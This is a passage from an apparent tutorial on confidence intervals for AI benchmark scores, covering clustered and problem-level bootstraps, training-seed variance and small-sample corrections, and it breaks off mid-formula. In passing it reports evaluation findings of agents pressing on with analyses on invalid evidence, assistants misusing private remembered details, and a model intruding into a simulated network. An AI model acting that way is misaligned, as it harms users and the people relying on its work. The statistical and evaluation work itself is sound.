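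For each problem, the products of all pairs, including each answer paired with itself, add up to the square of the summed deviations, so there is no need to multiply the pairs one by one. On problem A, all 20 answers lie 0.4 above the mean, so the total is (20 × 0.4)² = 64. On problem F, the deviations of the twelve successes and eight failures cancel, so the total is zero. The total over all ten problems is 400 × 1.70 = 680. Answers paired with themselves account for 48 of this (120 × 0.16 + 80 × 0.36), which leaves 632 for pairs of different answers.

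Dividing 632 by 200² gives 0.0158. Adding the ordinary variance of 0.0012 gives 0.0170, and the square root is a standard error of 0.130, the same as from the problem-clustered bootstrap. Most of the variance in this example comes from the 0.0158 term, which the ordinary formula leaves out.

Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks with related questions. The figures below are in points on each benchmark's 100-point scale.

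| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

RACE-H is a reading test like DROP, but its ratio is only slightly above 1, partly because it has about three questions per passage, compared with sixteen for DROP. Results on questions about the same passage were also much less correlated in RACE-H. Solving the design-effect formula for the ICC gives 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.5 for DROP, though these values are rough because the formula assumes groups of equal size.

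The ratio on DROP shows that a large benchmark can have the same problem as a small one. Miller concludes that the intervals published for reading tests in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models are probably too narrow.

### Published comparisons

Widening an interval does not always change the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how well four language models propose experiments that could refute a hypothesis. Each model wrote one proposal for each of 200 sets of four related research papers. For each set, another model judged all six pairings of the four proposals, making 1,200 comparisons in total. The researchers used these results to estimate an ability score for each model.

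The six comparisons within a set use the same papers and the same four proposals, so they are not independent. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two bootstraps, one that resampled the 1,200 comparisons individually and one that resampled the 200 sets, keeping each set's six comparisons together.

| Model | Interval width, resampling comparisons | Interval width, resampling sets | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
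| GPT-5.2 | 0.268 | 0.299 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.248 | 0.302 | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 0.245 | 0.311 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.277 | 0.333 | 20% |

The four models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples of problems and all 10,000 resamples of seeds. Their ability scores were 1.26, 0.74, −0.73 and −1.28. Even the closest two were about half a point apart, much too far for intervals 0.3 wide to put their order in doubt.

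An interval that is 11 to 27 percent wider corresponds to a design effect of about 1.2 to 1.6. The effect is small because each group has six members instead of 20, and each member is a contest between a different pair of models. GPT-5.2 beating GLM-5 on one set of papers gives little information about whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 will beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on it. Reruns of the same model on the same problem usually resemble each other far more, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much resampling problems would widen the interval in an evaluation with many seeds.

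A simulation by D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta, in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), comes closer to that situation. They studied computer-use agents, models that operate software by looking at the screen and clicking or typing. They built a benchmark of 15 imitation phone apps. Each app has several scenarios, such as sending money to someone, and each scenario appears in several configurations with different data, colours or starting screens. The agent attempts each configuration several times, and these attempts, which the paper calls rollouts, are seeds.

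The simulated evaluation had 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three rollouts per configuration. That makes 9,720 attempts on 120 scenarios. D'Oro and colleagues set the success rates to resemble results from real agents, generated 200 such evaluations, and counted how often each type of 95% interval contained the true average:

| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage |
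|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 17% |
| Rollouts and configurations | 56% |
| Rollouts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Resampling only the rollouts is the within-problem bootstrap, with each configuration treated as a problem. Its intervals missed the true average five times out of six, despite the thousands of attempts, because that average included scenarios and configurations outside the evaluation. The 95 percent figure comes from 200 simulated evaluations, so it is uncertain by about three percentage points in either direction.

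The simulation does not quite show that every level of resampling is necessary, although the researchers interpret the table that way. They added the levels cumulatively and put scenarios last, so the results do not show how well resampling whole scenarios alone would have worked. The variance formulas suggest it would have worked nearly as well as resampling every level, because a scenario's score already includes the variation from its configurations and rollouts.

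The simulated success rates also had a standard deviation of 0.25 between scenarios in an app, but only 0.05 between configurations of a scenario, so real differences between configurations can explain little of the rise from 17 to 56 percent. More of the rise probably comes from chance, because scores from three rollouts are noisy and resampling the configurations counts that noise again.

D'Oro and colleagues chose the 15 apps deliberately and treat them as fixed, so the procedure never resamples them. The interval therefore applies to new scenarios in these apps, not to new apps. An evaluation can combine the two targets by resampling some levels and holding others fixed.

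They also estimated how much performance someone would lose by relying on overconfident intervals to choose between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro for each app. For three apps, the difference was significant under the ordinary formula for independent attempts but not under the full bootstrap. The researchers calculated expected loss by multiplying the probability of picking the worse model by the performance gap. Using the bootstrap reduced the total from 9.8 to 6.0 percent. This measure favours cautious methods because it counts a loss only where the difference is significant, so a method that never gave a significant result would have no expected loss.

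### Problems as the unit in current evaluations

Some recent evaluations treat the problem as the unit of evidence. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) examined whether explicitly requesting high reasoning effort from Claude Sonnet 5 changes its accuracy and cost, compared with omitting the setting. The model answered the 30 problems of AIME 2026 five times under each condition. Each call was a separate request with no earlier conversation, so the five answers were independent given the problem.

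Before looking at the results, Moon committed to a problem-clustered bootstrap with 10,000 draws. Moon explains that repeated calls "never convert 30 items into 150 independent problems". With the effort setting left out, the model answered 137 of 150 correctly, or 91.3 percent, with an interval from 81.3 to 98.7 percent.

The formula for 150 independent answers would have given an interval of 86.8 to 95.8 percent. Moon's interval is about 1.9 times as wide, close to the maximum of 2.2 possible with five seeds. Squaring 1.9 and solving for the ICC gives roughly 0.7, similar to the values for agents on GAIA, though this is approximate because the bootstrap interval is not symmetric.

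When problems are resampled, a comparison of two conditions on the same problems can be more precise than either score. With high effort requested, the model gave 139 correct answers, a difference of 1.3 percentage points between the conditions. Whenever Moon's bootstrap drew a problem, it took the answers from both conditions, so a draw with many easy problems raised both scores and left the difference almost unchanged. The interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +4.7 points, less than half as wide as the interval for either score. If the two conditions had used separate sets of 30 problems, the interval for the difference would have been about three times as wide. Miller recommends pairing answers by problem for the same reason, and it narrows the interval whenever two models tend to get the same problems wrong.

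The same approach works when the repeated answers come from different wordings of a question. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) resample questions and keep all the rephrasings of each drawn question together. The variation within a question then comes from the model's sensitivity to wording as well as its random sampling.

Another option is to reduce the seeds on each problem to a single verdict before computing any interval. *PersistBench* tests whether chat assistants misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing a private matter into an unrelated answer. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated three responses for each of 200 test cases of this kind and counted a case as a failure if any response misused a memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 40 percent of cases, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 33.0 to 46.5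 percent. That is about as wide as expected from 200 independent verdicts, while 600 independent answers would have given an interval from about 36 to 44 percent.

When each case has a single verdict, an evaluator can resample only the cases. But the verdict records whether any of the three responses failed, which differs from the average failure rate. If a model misuses a memory in 20 percent of its responses to a case, the chance of at least one failure in three responses is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. Pulipaka and colleagues chose this measure because even one inappropriate use of a memory can have serious consequences. An evaluator who wants the failure rate of a single response should average the three results for each case and resample the cases.

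## When is an interval over seeds the right one to report?

An interval over seeds, which the within-problem bootstrap produces, is the right one to report when the claim is only about the problems in the evaluation. D'Oro and colleagues, writing about computer-use agents, phrase the question it answers as "how reliably does the agent solve *this* problem?" The dispute is about how often a benchmark score is meant to answer that question.

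### The case for the listed problems

A regression test is a clear example. A developer keeps a fixed list of tasks and reruns it after every change to a model, to see whether anything on the list has stopped working. Both versions are tested on the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty are not a source of error.

Suppose such a list consists of the ten problems from the earlier example, with 20 seeds each. The old version succeeded on 120 of 200 runs and the new one on 104, a drop of 8 percentage points. If results vary between runs as much as before, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.00035), or 0.026, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from 3 to 13 points. The developer can conclude that the new version is worse on this list.

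The seed-level bootstrap pools all the answers, which gives a standard error of 0.049 and an interval from a 2-point rise to an 18-point drop. Because this interval includes zero, the developer would miss the regression. The argument for the fixed-set target therefore supports the within-problem bootstrap, not the seed-level one.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives two more cases. One is a driving test whose questions are all published, so a learner needs to know only those answers. The other is an important open problem, such as P versus NP in computer science. If a model solved it, nobody would object that the sample size was one. But Wang points out that a model is very unlikely to solve such a problem, so the usual result is a failure, which gives almost no information. Once models start to succeed on a set of hard problems, the ordinary statistical standards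 apply to that set again.

A more general argument is that nobody drew the problems at random. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 12.3 percent used only convenience sampling, which means taking items from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0 percent used it for part of their sampling. Only 17.1 percent used any random sampling, including 7.0 percent that used only random sampling. These shares are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

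The random draws in a language model's answers, by contrast, really happen. A within-problem interval describes what would occur if someone ran the model again on the same problems, while an interval for new problems depends on a population that the benchmark's makers may never have defined. On this view, the narrower, within-problem interval is the only one that the experiment justifies.

### Why most readers need the wider interval

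However, few readers care about the listed problems themselves. Someone who looks up a model's score on a coding benchmark usually wants to know how well it will handle other code. Jo and Wilson argue that a score never measures capability directly, because treating it as evidence of capability is already an inference. They regard a benchmark's questions as independent draws from a distribution that its makers define only implicitly. This distribution plays the same role as Miller's super-population.

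An interval over seeds leaves out the variation that comes from sampling the questions, as an example from Wang shows. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and both give the same answers every time they are rerun. The interval over seeds has zero width, and B is certainly better on these 100 questions. But if the questions are a random sample, each count has a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of two is no reason to expect B to do better on another 100.

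For this reason, Wang considers it incorrect to base a general benchmark's confidence intervals on variation between runs alone. The paper's example is Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Wang makes exceptions only for memorizing a specific set of questions and for solving specific important problems. These exceptions are too narrow, because they leave out regression tests and evaluations for a hospital that uses only 12 report forms. Still, most published scores are meant to indicate performance on problems outside the set.

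Defenders of the fixed-set target can answer that resampling a set of problems does not make it representative. Bean and colleagues use the AIME as an example. Students sit it without calculators, so the setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score would not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers. A bootstrap that resamples AIME problems never draws one with awkward numbers, so its interval applies at best to problems that the same setters might have written.

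This objection is correct, but it is not a reason to prefer the narrower interval. Both intervals have the same centre, so if that centre is wrong for mathematics in general, the narrower one is more likely to miss the true value. The wider interval at least accounts for the error that would remain even if the problems were a fair sample.

How much this helps depends on the size of the problem set. Suppose success rates vary across problems with a variance of 0.12, and the set is 10 points easier than the population of interest. With 30 problems, the variation between problems alone gives an interval of about ±12 points, which is larger than the 10-point bias. With 1,200 problems, the interval is about ±2 points, much smaller than the bias. An unrepresentative set is therefore a more serious objection to the intervals of large benchmarks than to those of small ones.

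Choosing problems deliberately can also make the wider interval too wide. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 55.2 percent of benchmarks at least partly used targeted sampling, in which the makers map out a range of tasks and choose items to cover it. If a set is designed to have five easy and five hard problems, a new version built the same way would have the same mix. A bootstrap that draws from all ten problems sometimes picks eight easy ones, which the design rules out. Resampling the easy and hard problems separately avoids this, much as D'Oro and colleagues resample scenarios separately within each app.

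### One problem attempted ten times

The two targets differ most when an evaluation has only one problem. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one of the institute's test ranges in 3 of 10 attempts. A test range is a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into.

For three successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. "Exact" means that it comes from the binomial distribution rather than a bell-shaped approximation. The lower limit is the true rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time (6.7 percent), and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally rare (65.2 percent).

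The within-problem bootstrap does worse with so few runs. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, drawing ten results with replacement gives no successes 2.8 percent of the time, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 60 percent, even though the three successes rule out a success rate of zero.

D'Oro and colleagues examined the same difficulty in simulations based on their benchmark results. With three attempts at a configuration, the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors contained the true success rate only 25 percent of the time. Most configurations produced three failures or three successes, which gave an interval of zero width. They recommend the Wilson score interval, which has nonzero width in those cases and contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, it runs from about 11 to 60 percent.

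None of these intervals applies to other ranges. A problem-clustered bootstrap with one problem draws that problem every time, so every resample has a score of 0.30 and the interval has zero width. The standard-error formula gives no result, because it divides by m − 1, which is zero.

More attempts on this range would not help to estimate the average success rate over other ranges. Suppose the institute had picked this range at random from a large collection, and thousands of attempts had shown that the model's success rate on it is exactly 30 percent. The average over the collection could still be 0.75 percent, if the model had a 30 percent success rate on one range in 40 and never completed the others. The institute would then have had a 2.5 percent chance of picking a range like this one. If the model always completed the others instead, the average would be about 98 percent. Without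 further assumptions about the collection, a 95% interval would have to run from less than 1 percent to about 98 percent. Even that interval has no justification if the institute did not choose the range at random.

### When each seed is a separately trained model

With ordinary seeds, a run on one problem is independent of the runs on any other. When each seed stands for a whole training run, results can be linked across problems. A developer who trains a model five times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, gets five models, each of which answers every problem. If the third model happens to turn out well, it may do better on all the problems.

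Statisticians call this a crossed design, because every training run is tested on every problem. Ordinary seeds are nested, meaning each belongs to a single problem, so shuffling the answers within a row of the table loses no information. Shuffling a row of a crossed table would lose track of which model gave each answer, because each column holds one model's results.

The variance of the mean score then has an extra term. Let β² be the variance between training runs in average success rate, and let σ² now stand for the variation that neither the problem nor the training run explains. With m problems and k training runs,

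Var(mean score) = τ²/m + β²/k + σ²/(mk).

Adding problems does not reduce β²/k. The standard error Miller recommends for ordinary seeds, computed from the problem averages, omits this term. A good or bad set of training runs moves all the problem averages together, so the spread between them does not reflect this variation.

Suppose τ² is 0.12, σ² is 0.10, and the standard deviation between training runs is 3 percentage points, so β² is 0.0009. With 30 problems and five training runs, the standard error is 7.0 points, and leaving out β² would give 6.8. With 3,000 problems, it is 1.5 points, and leaving out β² would give 0.7. In small evaluations, the choice of problems usually affects a single score more than the training runs do. Training runs matter more when two training methods are compared on the same problems, because pairing the answers removes much of the variation between problems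 but none of the variation between runs.

Whether to include β² depends on the claim. Someone choosing a released model will use the model from one training run, so other possible runs are irrelevant. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another needs to account for them.

Wang shows why an evaluator must know which kind of seed the data contain. An evaluator can estimate run-to-run variance on a fixed set of problems from the spread of the runs' overall scores, or by averaging the variance within each problem and dividing by the number of problems. For ordinary seeds both methods are correct, but the second is far more precise. In a simulation with 100 problems and five runs, the first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second, because it relied on only five overall scores. For training seeds the second method is wrong, because it assumes that the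 random variation in a run's score on one problem is independent of the variation on the others.

Wang also compared pairs of models whose training differed only in the seed, using an ordinary significance test based on variation between problems. Significant differences were rarer than chance would produce on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, and more common than chance would produce on a benchmark labelled "nq". A significant difference between two such models can be real, meaning that one would also do better on new questions. But since both models came from the same method, the difference is not evidence about which method is better.

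### From Atari games to two-way resampling

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and error, faced the problem of having few training runs before language-model researchers did. They often tested a method by training new agents several times on each game in a collection of Atari video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) found that average scores over a handful of games ranked methods unreliably. Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the training runs separately for each game.

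This is a within-problem bootstrap, with a game as the problem and a training run as the seed. It suits the usual Atari experiment because an agent trained on one game does not play the others, so the training runs are nested within games even though each one is a separate agent. The bootstrap holds the games fixed, but the group's software library, rliable, can also resample them, which adds the new-problem target.

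A language model answers every problem, so resampling its training runs separately for each problem would break up the columns. Art Owen's *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (2007) describes a method for crossed data, such as ratings that many customers give to many products. For an evaluation, it works as follows:

1. Draw m problems with replacement.
2. Separately, draw k training runs with replacement.
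3. Take the answer of every drawn training run to every drawn problem, and average them.

If problem B comes up twice and training run 3 comes up twice, run 3's answer to problem B counts four times. A poor training run that comes up often lowers the score on every problem in that round, as it would in a real repetition. For a complete table, the method estimates a variance of about τ²/m + β²/k + 3σ²/(mk). It counts the remaining variation three times, much as the two-stage bootstrap counts luck twice, so its intervals tend to be slightly too wide. The extra width is small when there are many problems and many training runs.

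Compressing a model, like training it, can involve random choices that affect every problem. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, and some methods use a small random sample of text to decide how to round them. A different sample produces a slightly different model. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two such methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on eight combinations of model and benchmark, using the same five text samples for both. In five of the eight, which method scored higher depended on the sample.

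In one of those comparisons, on 1,000 school mathematics problems, the average scores were 74.28 and 73.70 percent. A gap that small would likely reverse sometimes even if the text sample had little effect. But in seven of the eight combinations, changing the sample moved the gap over a range at least as large as the gap, so a ranking based on one sample was little better than arbitrary.

Some shared choices, such as the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's output, are not random draws. In a small exploratory test of one model, Singh also changed this rule, and the score on the same mathematics benchmark rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent with the outputs unchanged. No bootstrap over problems or seeds would have revealed this effect.

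### Two verdicts that changed with the resampling

In two studies from September 2026, whether an interval excluded zero depended on how training seeds were treated. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) studied how the order of training data affects a language model. In one experiment, Sweeney trained models on two sources of preference data in both orders, applied a calculated correction to one model's weights, and measured the fraction of the performance gap between the two models that the correction closed. A value of 1 means the gap disappeared, and a negative value means it grew.

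Each of the six pairs of sources had three seeds, with ten trials per seed. Trials that share a seed may resemble one another, so the seed is the cluster. The table gives the 95% bootstrap intervals for the average share of the gap closed.

| Data sources | Resampling trials | Resampling seeds |
|---|---|---|
| False QA and FLAN | 0.561 to 0.767 | 0.425 to 0.772 |
| False QA and ShareGPT | 0.157 to 0.703 | 0.126 to 0.536 |
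| False QA and UltraChat | 0.477 to 0.798 | −0.386 to 0.669 |
| FLAN and ShareGPT | 0.247 to 0.776 | −2.306 to 0.825 |
| FLAN and UltraChat | 0.645 to 0.788 | 0.455 to 0.754 |
| UltraChat and ShareGPT | 0.219 to 0.665 | −0.107 to 0.604 |

All six intervals exclude zero when the trials are resampled, but only three do when the seeds are.

The intervals over seeds are not reliable 95% intervals either. With three seeds, a bootstrap sample consists entirely of the worst seed with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the same holds for the best seed. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so for a plain average the interval runs from the worst seed's result to the best's. Three independent results all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so this range contains the median only 75% of the time. Sweeney therefore calls these intervals descriptive.

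The evidence for most individual pairs is therefore weaker than the intervals over trials suggest. The average over all six pairs is better supported, since resampling the seeds still gives an interval from 0.469 to 0.676. That interval treats the six pairs as fixed, so it does not apply to other combinations of data.

In the other study, *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) used encoders rather than language models. An encoder condenses data into a short list of numbers, and they trained theirs on sensor records of people's behaviour at home. They wanted to know whether longer records make an encoder lose information about how that behaviour changes. For each set-up they trained five encoders with different seeds and tested them on the same households, which is a crossed design.

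In one comparison, the longer records appeared to increase this information by 0.0037 units. When the researchers averaged the five seeds and then resampled only the households, the interval ran from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. When they resampled both households and seeds, the interval was more than twice as wide, from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and they reported no effect.

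The size of the change is plausible. Mahmood and colleagues report standard deviations between seeds of 0.006 to 0.008, so averaging five seeds leaves a standard error of about 0.003 from seeds alone. That is nearly as large as the apparent effect, and adding households would not reduce it. Larger effects in the same analysis still had intervals that excluded zero, including a fall of 0.0211 with an interval from 0.0101 to 0.0337. The researchers had a separate reason not to count the small increase as a finding, because it changed sign when they used different validation data to tune their analysis.

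## Can a problem-level bootstrap be trusted with ten or thirty problems?

With ten problems, a problem-clustered bootstrap gives 95% intervals that are clearly too narrow. They contain the new-problem target about 90% of the time if the problem scores roughly follow a bell curve, and sometimes far less often if they do not. With thirty problems and middling scores, coverage is about 94%, which is close enough for most purposes. But thirty problems can still be too few when the model solves nearly all or nearly none of them.

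### Two missing corrections

With m problems, the bootstrap variance is too small by a factor of (m − 1)/m, because the bootstrap treats the observed scores as the whole population. Multiplying the variance by m/(m − 1) corrects this and, with ten problems, widens the interval by about 5 percent.

The other correction is to the factor 1.96, which assumes that the standard error is known, when it is actually estimated from the same few scores. Some samples of ten happen to contain problems with unusually similar scores, which makes their intervals too short and the most likely to miss the true mean. The t distribution allows for this by using a larger factor when there are fewer problems, which is 2.26 for ten problems.

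If problem scores are normally distributed, the bootstrap's coverage is roughly the probability that a t-distributed variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom falls within 1.96 × √((m − 1)/m) of zero. The table lists this probability and how much both corrections together widen the interval.

| Problems | Bootstrap coverage | Coverage with m − 1 but still 1.96 | t factor | Widening from both corrections |
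|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 88% | 2.78 | 58% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 2.26 | 22% |
| 15 | 92% | 93% | 2.14 | 13% |
| 30 | 94% | 94% | 2.05 | 6% |
| 100 | 95% | 95% | 1.98 | 2% |

The number of seeds does not appear in the table. D'Oro and colleagues found 95 percent coverage in their simulation of computer-use agents, but they had 120 scenarios to resample, so neither correction would have made much difference.

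### Skewed scores and missing hard problems

The table overstates coverage for real evaluations. At 100 independent problems it gives coverage of nearly 95 percent, but Bowyer and colleagues measured 92.5 percent in simulations with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The two corrections explain less than half a percentage point of that gap. Most of the rest comes from success rates near 0 or 1, where scores are skewed.

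Skewness makes the interval less reliable because it links the error in the mean to the error in the standard error. Suppose a model has a 95 percent success rate on nine-tenths of the problems in a population and a 5 percent success rate on the rest. Its average success rate is 86 percent, and the ICC is about 0.6, which is ordinary for repeated runs. A random sample of ten problems has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of including no hard ones. In that case, all ten scores are near 0.95, so the mean is too high and the spread is far too small. With 20 seeds per problem, the interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.98 and misses 0.86.

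Coverage in this example therefore can't be much above 65 percent. The t factor barely helps, because the standard error it multiplies is much too small. More seeds would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. With thirty problems, the chance of drawing no hard ones drops to 4 percent. Another 14 percent of evaluations contain just one hard problem, and the lower limit is then very close to 0.86.

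Anglin found the same pattern in simulations with independent observations. At a true rate of 0.95 and a sample size of ten, the ordinary percentile bootstrap interval covered the true rate only 38 percent of the time. About 60 percent of such samples contain no failures (0.95¹⁰), and these account for nearly all the misses. Across high success rates, most misses occurred because the lower limit was above the true rate. An interval that is too narrow therefore usually makes a strong model look better than it is.

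A percentile interval stretches further towards the hard problems when the sample contains some, so it captures part of the skewness. But a resample can only repeat problems the evaluator already has.

Anglin's simulation of texts nested within people shows how much this matters with repeated observations. The simulated population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each, and the classifier's success rate varied between people with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Anglin drew 1,000 samples for each number of people, from 5 to 50. With about 30 texts per person, the coverage of the plain problem-clustered bootstrap never reached 95 percent, and it was below 90 percent whenever there were fewer than 20 people. The calculation for normal scores would give almost 93 percent at 19 people, so skewness evidently lowered coverage by several more points.

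An interval that ignored the grouping and treated the answers as independent contained the true rate only about 65 percent of the time in the same setting. Even with too few problems, a problem-level bootstrap is therefore much better than pooling the answers.

The simulation used a single average success rate and an ICC of only about 0.1. Repeated runs usually have higher ICCs. At the same average, a higher ICC means that most problems score near 1 and a few score near 0, which increases the skewness.

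### The cluster t interval

The simplest remedy is to multiply Miller's standard error of the m problem averages by the t factor for m − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 1.96. This makes both missing corrections, since Miller's standard error already divides by m − 1.

In the example with ten problems and 20 seeds each, the squared distances sum to 1.70. The standard error is √(1.70/9/10), or 0.137. The half-width is 2.262 × 0.137, or 0.31, compared with 0.26 from the bootstrap. The interval runs from 0.29 to 0.91.

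The t interval has exactly 95 percent coverage if problem scores are independent and normally distributed. Real scores tend to cluster at 0 and 1, but that alone has little effect on coverage if the two groups are of similar size. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems in a population and never solves the other half. With ten problems, an interval of plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors contains the true average of 0.5 only if the model solves between three and seven of them, which happens 89 percent of the time. The t interval also contains it when the model solves two or eight, so its coverage is 98 percent.

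The method is less suitable for skewed scores, and its limits can fall below 0 or above 100 percent. For Moon's score of 91.3 percent on the 30 AIME problems of 2026, widening the bootstrap interval by 6 percent and centring it on the score would put the upper limit slightly above 100 percent.

Bowyer and colleagues show results for t intervals only for the difference between two models. These intervals had better coverage than those using the factor 1.96, but they rejected the method because its intervals were more than 1 wide for small samples, while the interval from 0 to 1 would always be correct. That argument would work for a single score, but a difference between two success rates can range from −1 to 1, so the interval that is always correct has a width of 2. Very wide intervals are also mainly a problem with about three observations. With ten, the t factor is only 15 percent larger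 than 1.96.

Applying the correction to published results can show whether a conclusion depends on it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents stop or change course in an industrial data analysis when an earlier check shows that the data can't support the next step. Its 97 tasks come from 15 cases, and tasks from one case share the same structure, so the researchers resampled whole cases. At matched decision points, the agents took the right route 92 percent of the time when they should have continued, but only 19 percent when they should have stopped or changed course. The interval for the 73-point gap ran from 59 to 87 points.

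With 15 cases, coverage is about 92 percent. Widening the interval by 13 percent gives roughly 57 to 89 points, so the finding still holds. Peng and colleagues also had experts review a sample of reports from 12 cases. They estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47 percent of the decisions where they should have stopped or changed course, with an interval from 31 to 61 percent. The correction for 12 cases widens this to about 29 to 65 percent. The estimate was already imprecise, and having only 12 cases matters more than the correction.

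These examples support Miller's view that a plain average usually doesn't need a bootstrap. Resampling ten scores adds no information about an eleventh problem, and the formula with m − 1 has slightly better coverage. However, the formula has the same weakness as the bootstrap if the evaluator keeps the factor 1.96. Bowyer and colleagues therefore reject both methods for small evaluations. They accept that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a sample is large enough. They also argue that better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse with large samples.

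### Flipping signs: the wild cluster bootstrap

Economists have the same problem when their data come from only a few regions or schools. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) studied tests with between five and thirty such clusters. (This is Douglas Miller, not the Miller who wrote the guide to model evaluations.) Standard methods that should have rejected a true hypothesis 5 percent of the time could reject it about 10 percent of the time, and their bootstrap methods brought the rate back to 5 percent.

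The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every problem in every round and randomly changes the direction of its deviation. To test whether the true average could be some value c:

1. Subtract c from each problem score.
2. Compute the t statistic, which is the average deviation divided by its standard error.
3. Toss a coin for each problem and reverse the sign of its deviation if the coin shows heads.
4. Recompute the t statistic, and repeat for many sets of tosses.
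5. Reject c if fewer than 5 percent of the recomputed statistics are at least as far from zero as the original.

The 95% interval contains every c that the test does not reject. For a plain average, the test is equivalent to the sign-flip test that Kübler and colleagues use.

With ten problems, a shortcut avoids random tosses. It averages the scores within each of the 1,023 possible groups of one or more problems, sorts the averages, and drops the lowest 24 and the highest 24. The interval runs from the lowest remaining average to the highest. This works because reversing a group's deviations leaves the total at least as high as before only if the group's average is c or less. For the ten-problem example, the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.97. It extends further above the mean of 0.60 than below it, whereas the t interval is always symmetric.

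The method doesn't require normally distributed scores, but it assumes that deviations from the true average are equally likely to go in either direction, and it can fail badly if they aren't. In the example with rare hard problems, a sample with no hard problems has no group average below its lowest score, so the interval still misses 0.86. The method also needs at least six problems. With five, there are only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and a test at the 5 percent level can never reject.

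That limit affected a result in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), which tested how well language models find faults in other models' work. In one experiment, a model reviewed 81 faulty scientific programs from 30 problems. Focusing the task description on one step of the calculation reduced the share flagged from 87.7 to 72.8 percent. The problem-clustered bootstrap gave an interval of 2.7 to 28.6 points for this fall, which excludes zero, but a sign-flip test on the same problems gave a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

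The test gives a p-value of 0.0625 when only five problems change and all five change in the same direction. The same value occurs in another of Dong's comparisons, with 19 problems, where the changes did all go the same way. In such cases, only five of the 19 or 30 problems in the sample provide evidence about the direction of the effect.

A percentile bootstrap interval can exclude zero even when the evidence for a difference is weak. Suppose four problems out of thirty change, all in the same direction. A resample shows no change only if it omits all four, which happens 1.4 percent of the time ((26/30)³⁰). That is less than the 2.5 percent cut off at each end, so the interval excludes zero. But if the new task description had no real effect, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. The sign-flip test therefore gives a p-value of 0.125, which describes the evidence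 much better.

Dong's coverage simulation tested only intervals for single rates, so it does not show how well the intervals for differences perform. In a separate experiment on four datasets, Dong considered four too few to resample and resampled only the items within each. The resulting intervals are valid for those four datasets but leave out variation between datasets.

### Artificial answers and adjusted sample sizes

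Anglin's pseudo-count bootstrap adds an artificial problem with one correct and one incorrect answer. This prevents the interval from having zero width when every real answer is correct, and it pulls the limits towards one half. In the simulation with about three texts per person, it brought the coverage of the problem-clustered version close to 95 percent.

The correction has less effect as the number of seeds grows, because the artificial problem always has two answers. When each real person has three texts, an artificial person with two texts gets two-thirds of a real person's weight. In the example with 20 seeds per problem, the artificial problem supplies only 2 of 202 answers, and the bootstrap standard error barely changes, from 0.130 to about 0.129. This helps explain why adding an artificial person did not bring Anglin's problem-clustered version up to 95 percent coverage with 20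 people and about 30 texts each.

Adding more artificial answers is risky too. In Anglin's simulations with independent observations, adding two artificial successes and two artificial failures sometimes reduced coverage to 25 percent when the true rate was 0.9 or higher and the sample was smaller than 50. The extra failures pulled the whole interval below the true rate.

For data with many texts per person, Anglin recommends a formula instead. It corrects the number of answers in two steps and puts the result into the Wilson interval:

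1. Divide the number of answers by the design effect to get the effective sample size.
2. Multiply by (1.96/t)², where t is the t factor for m − 1 degrees of freedom. Call the result n.
3. With p̂ as the mean score and z = 1.96, compute

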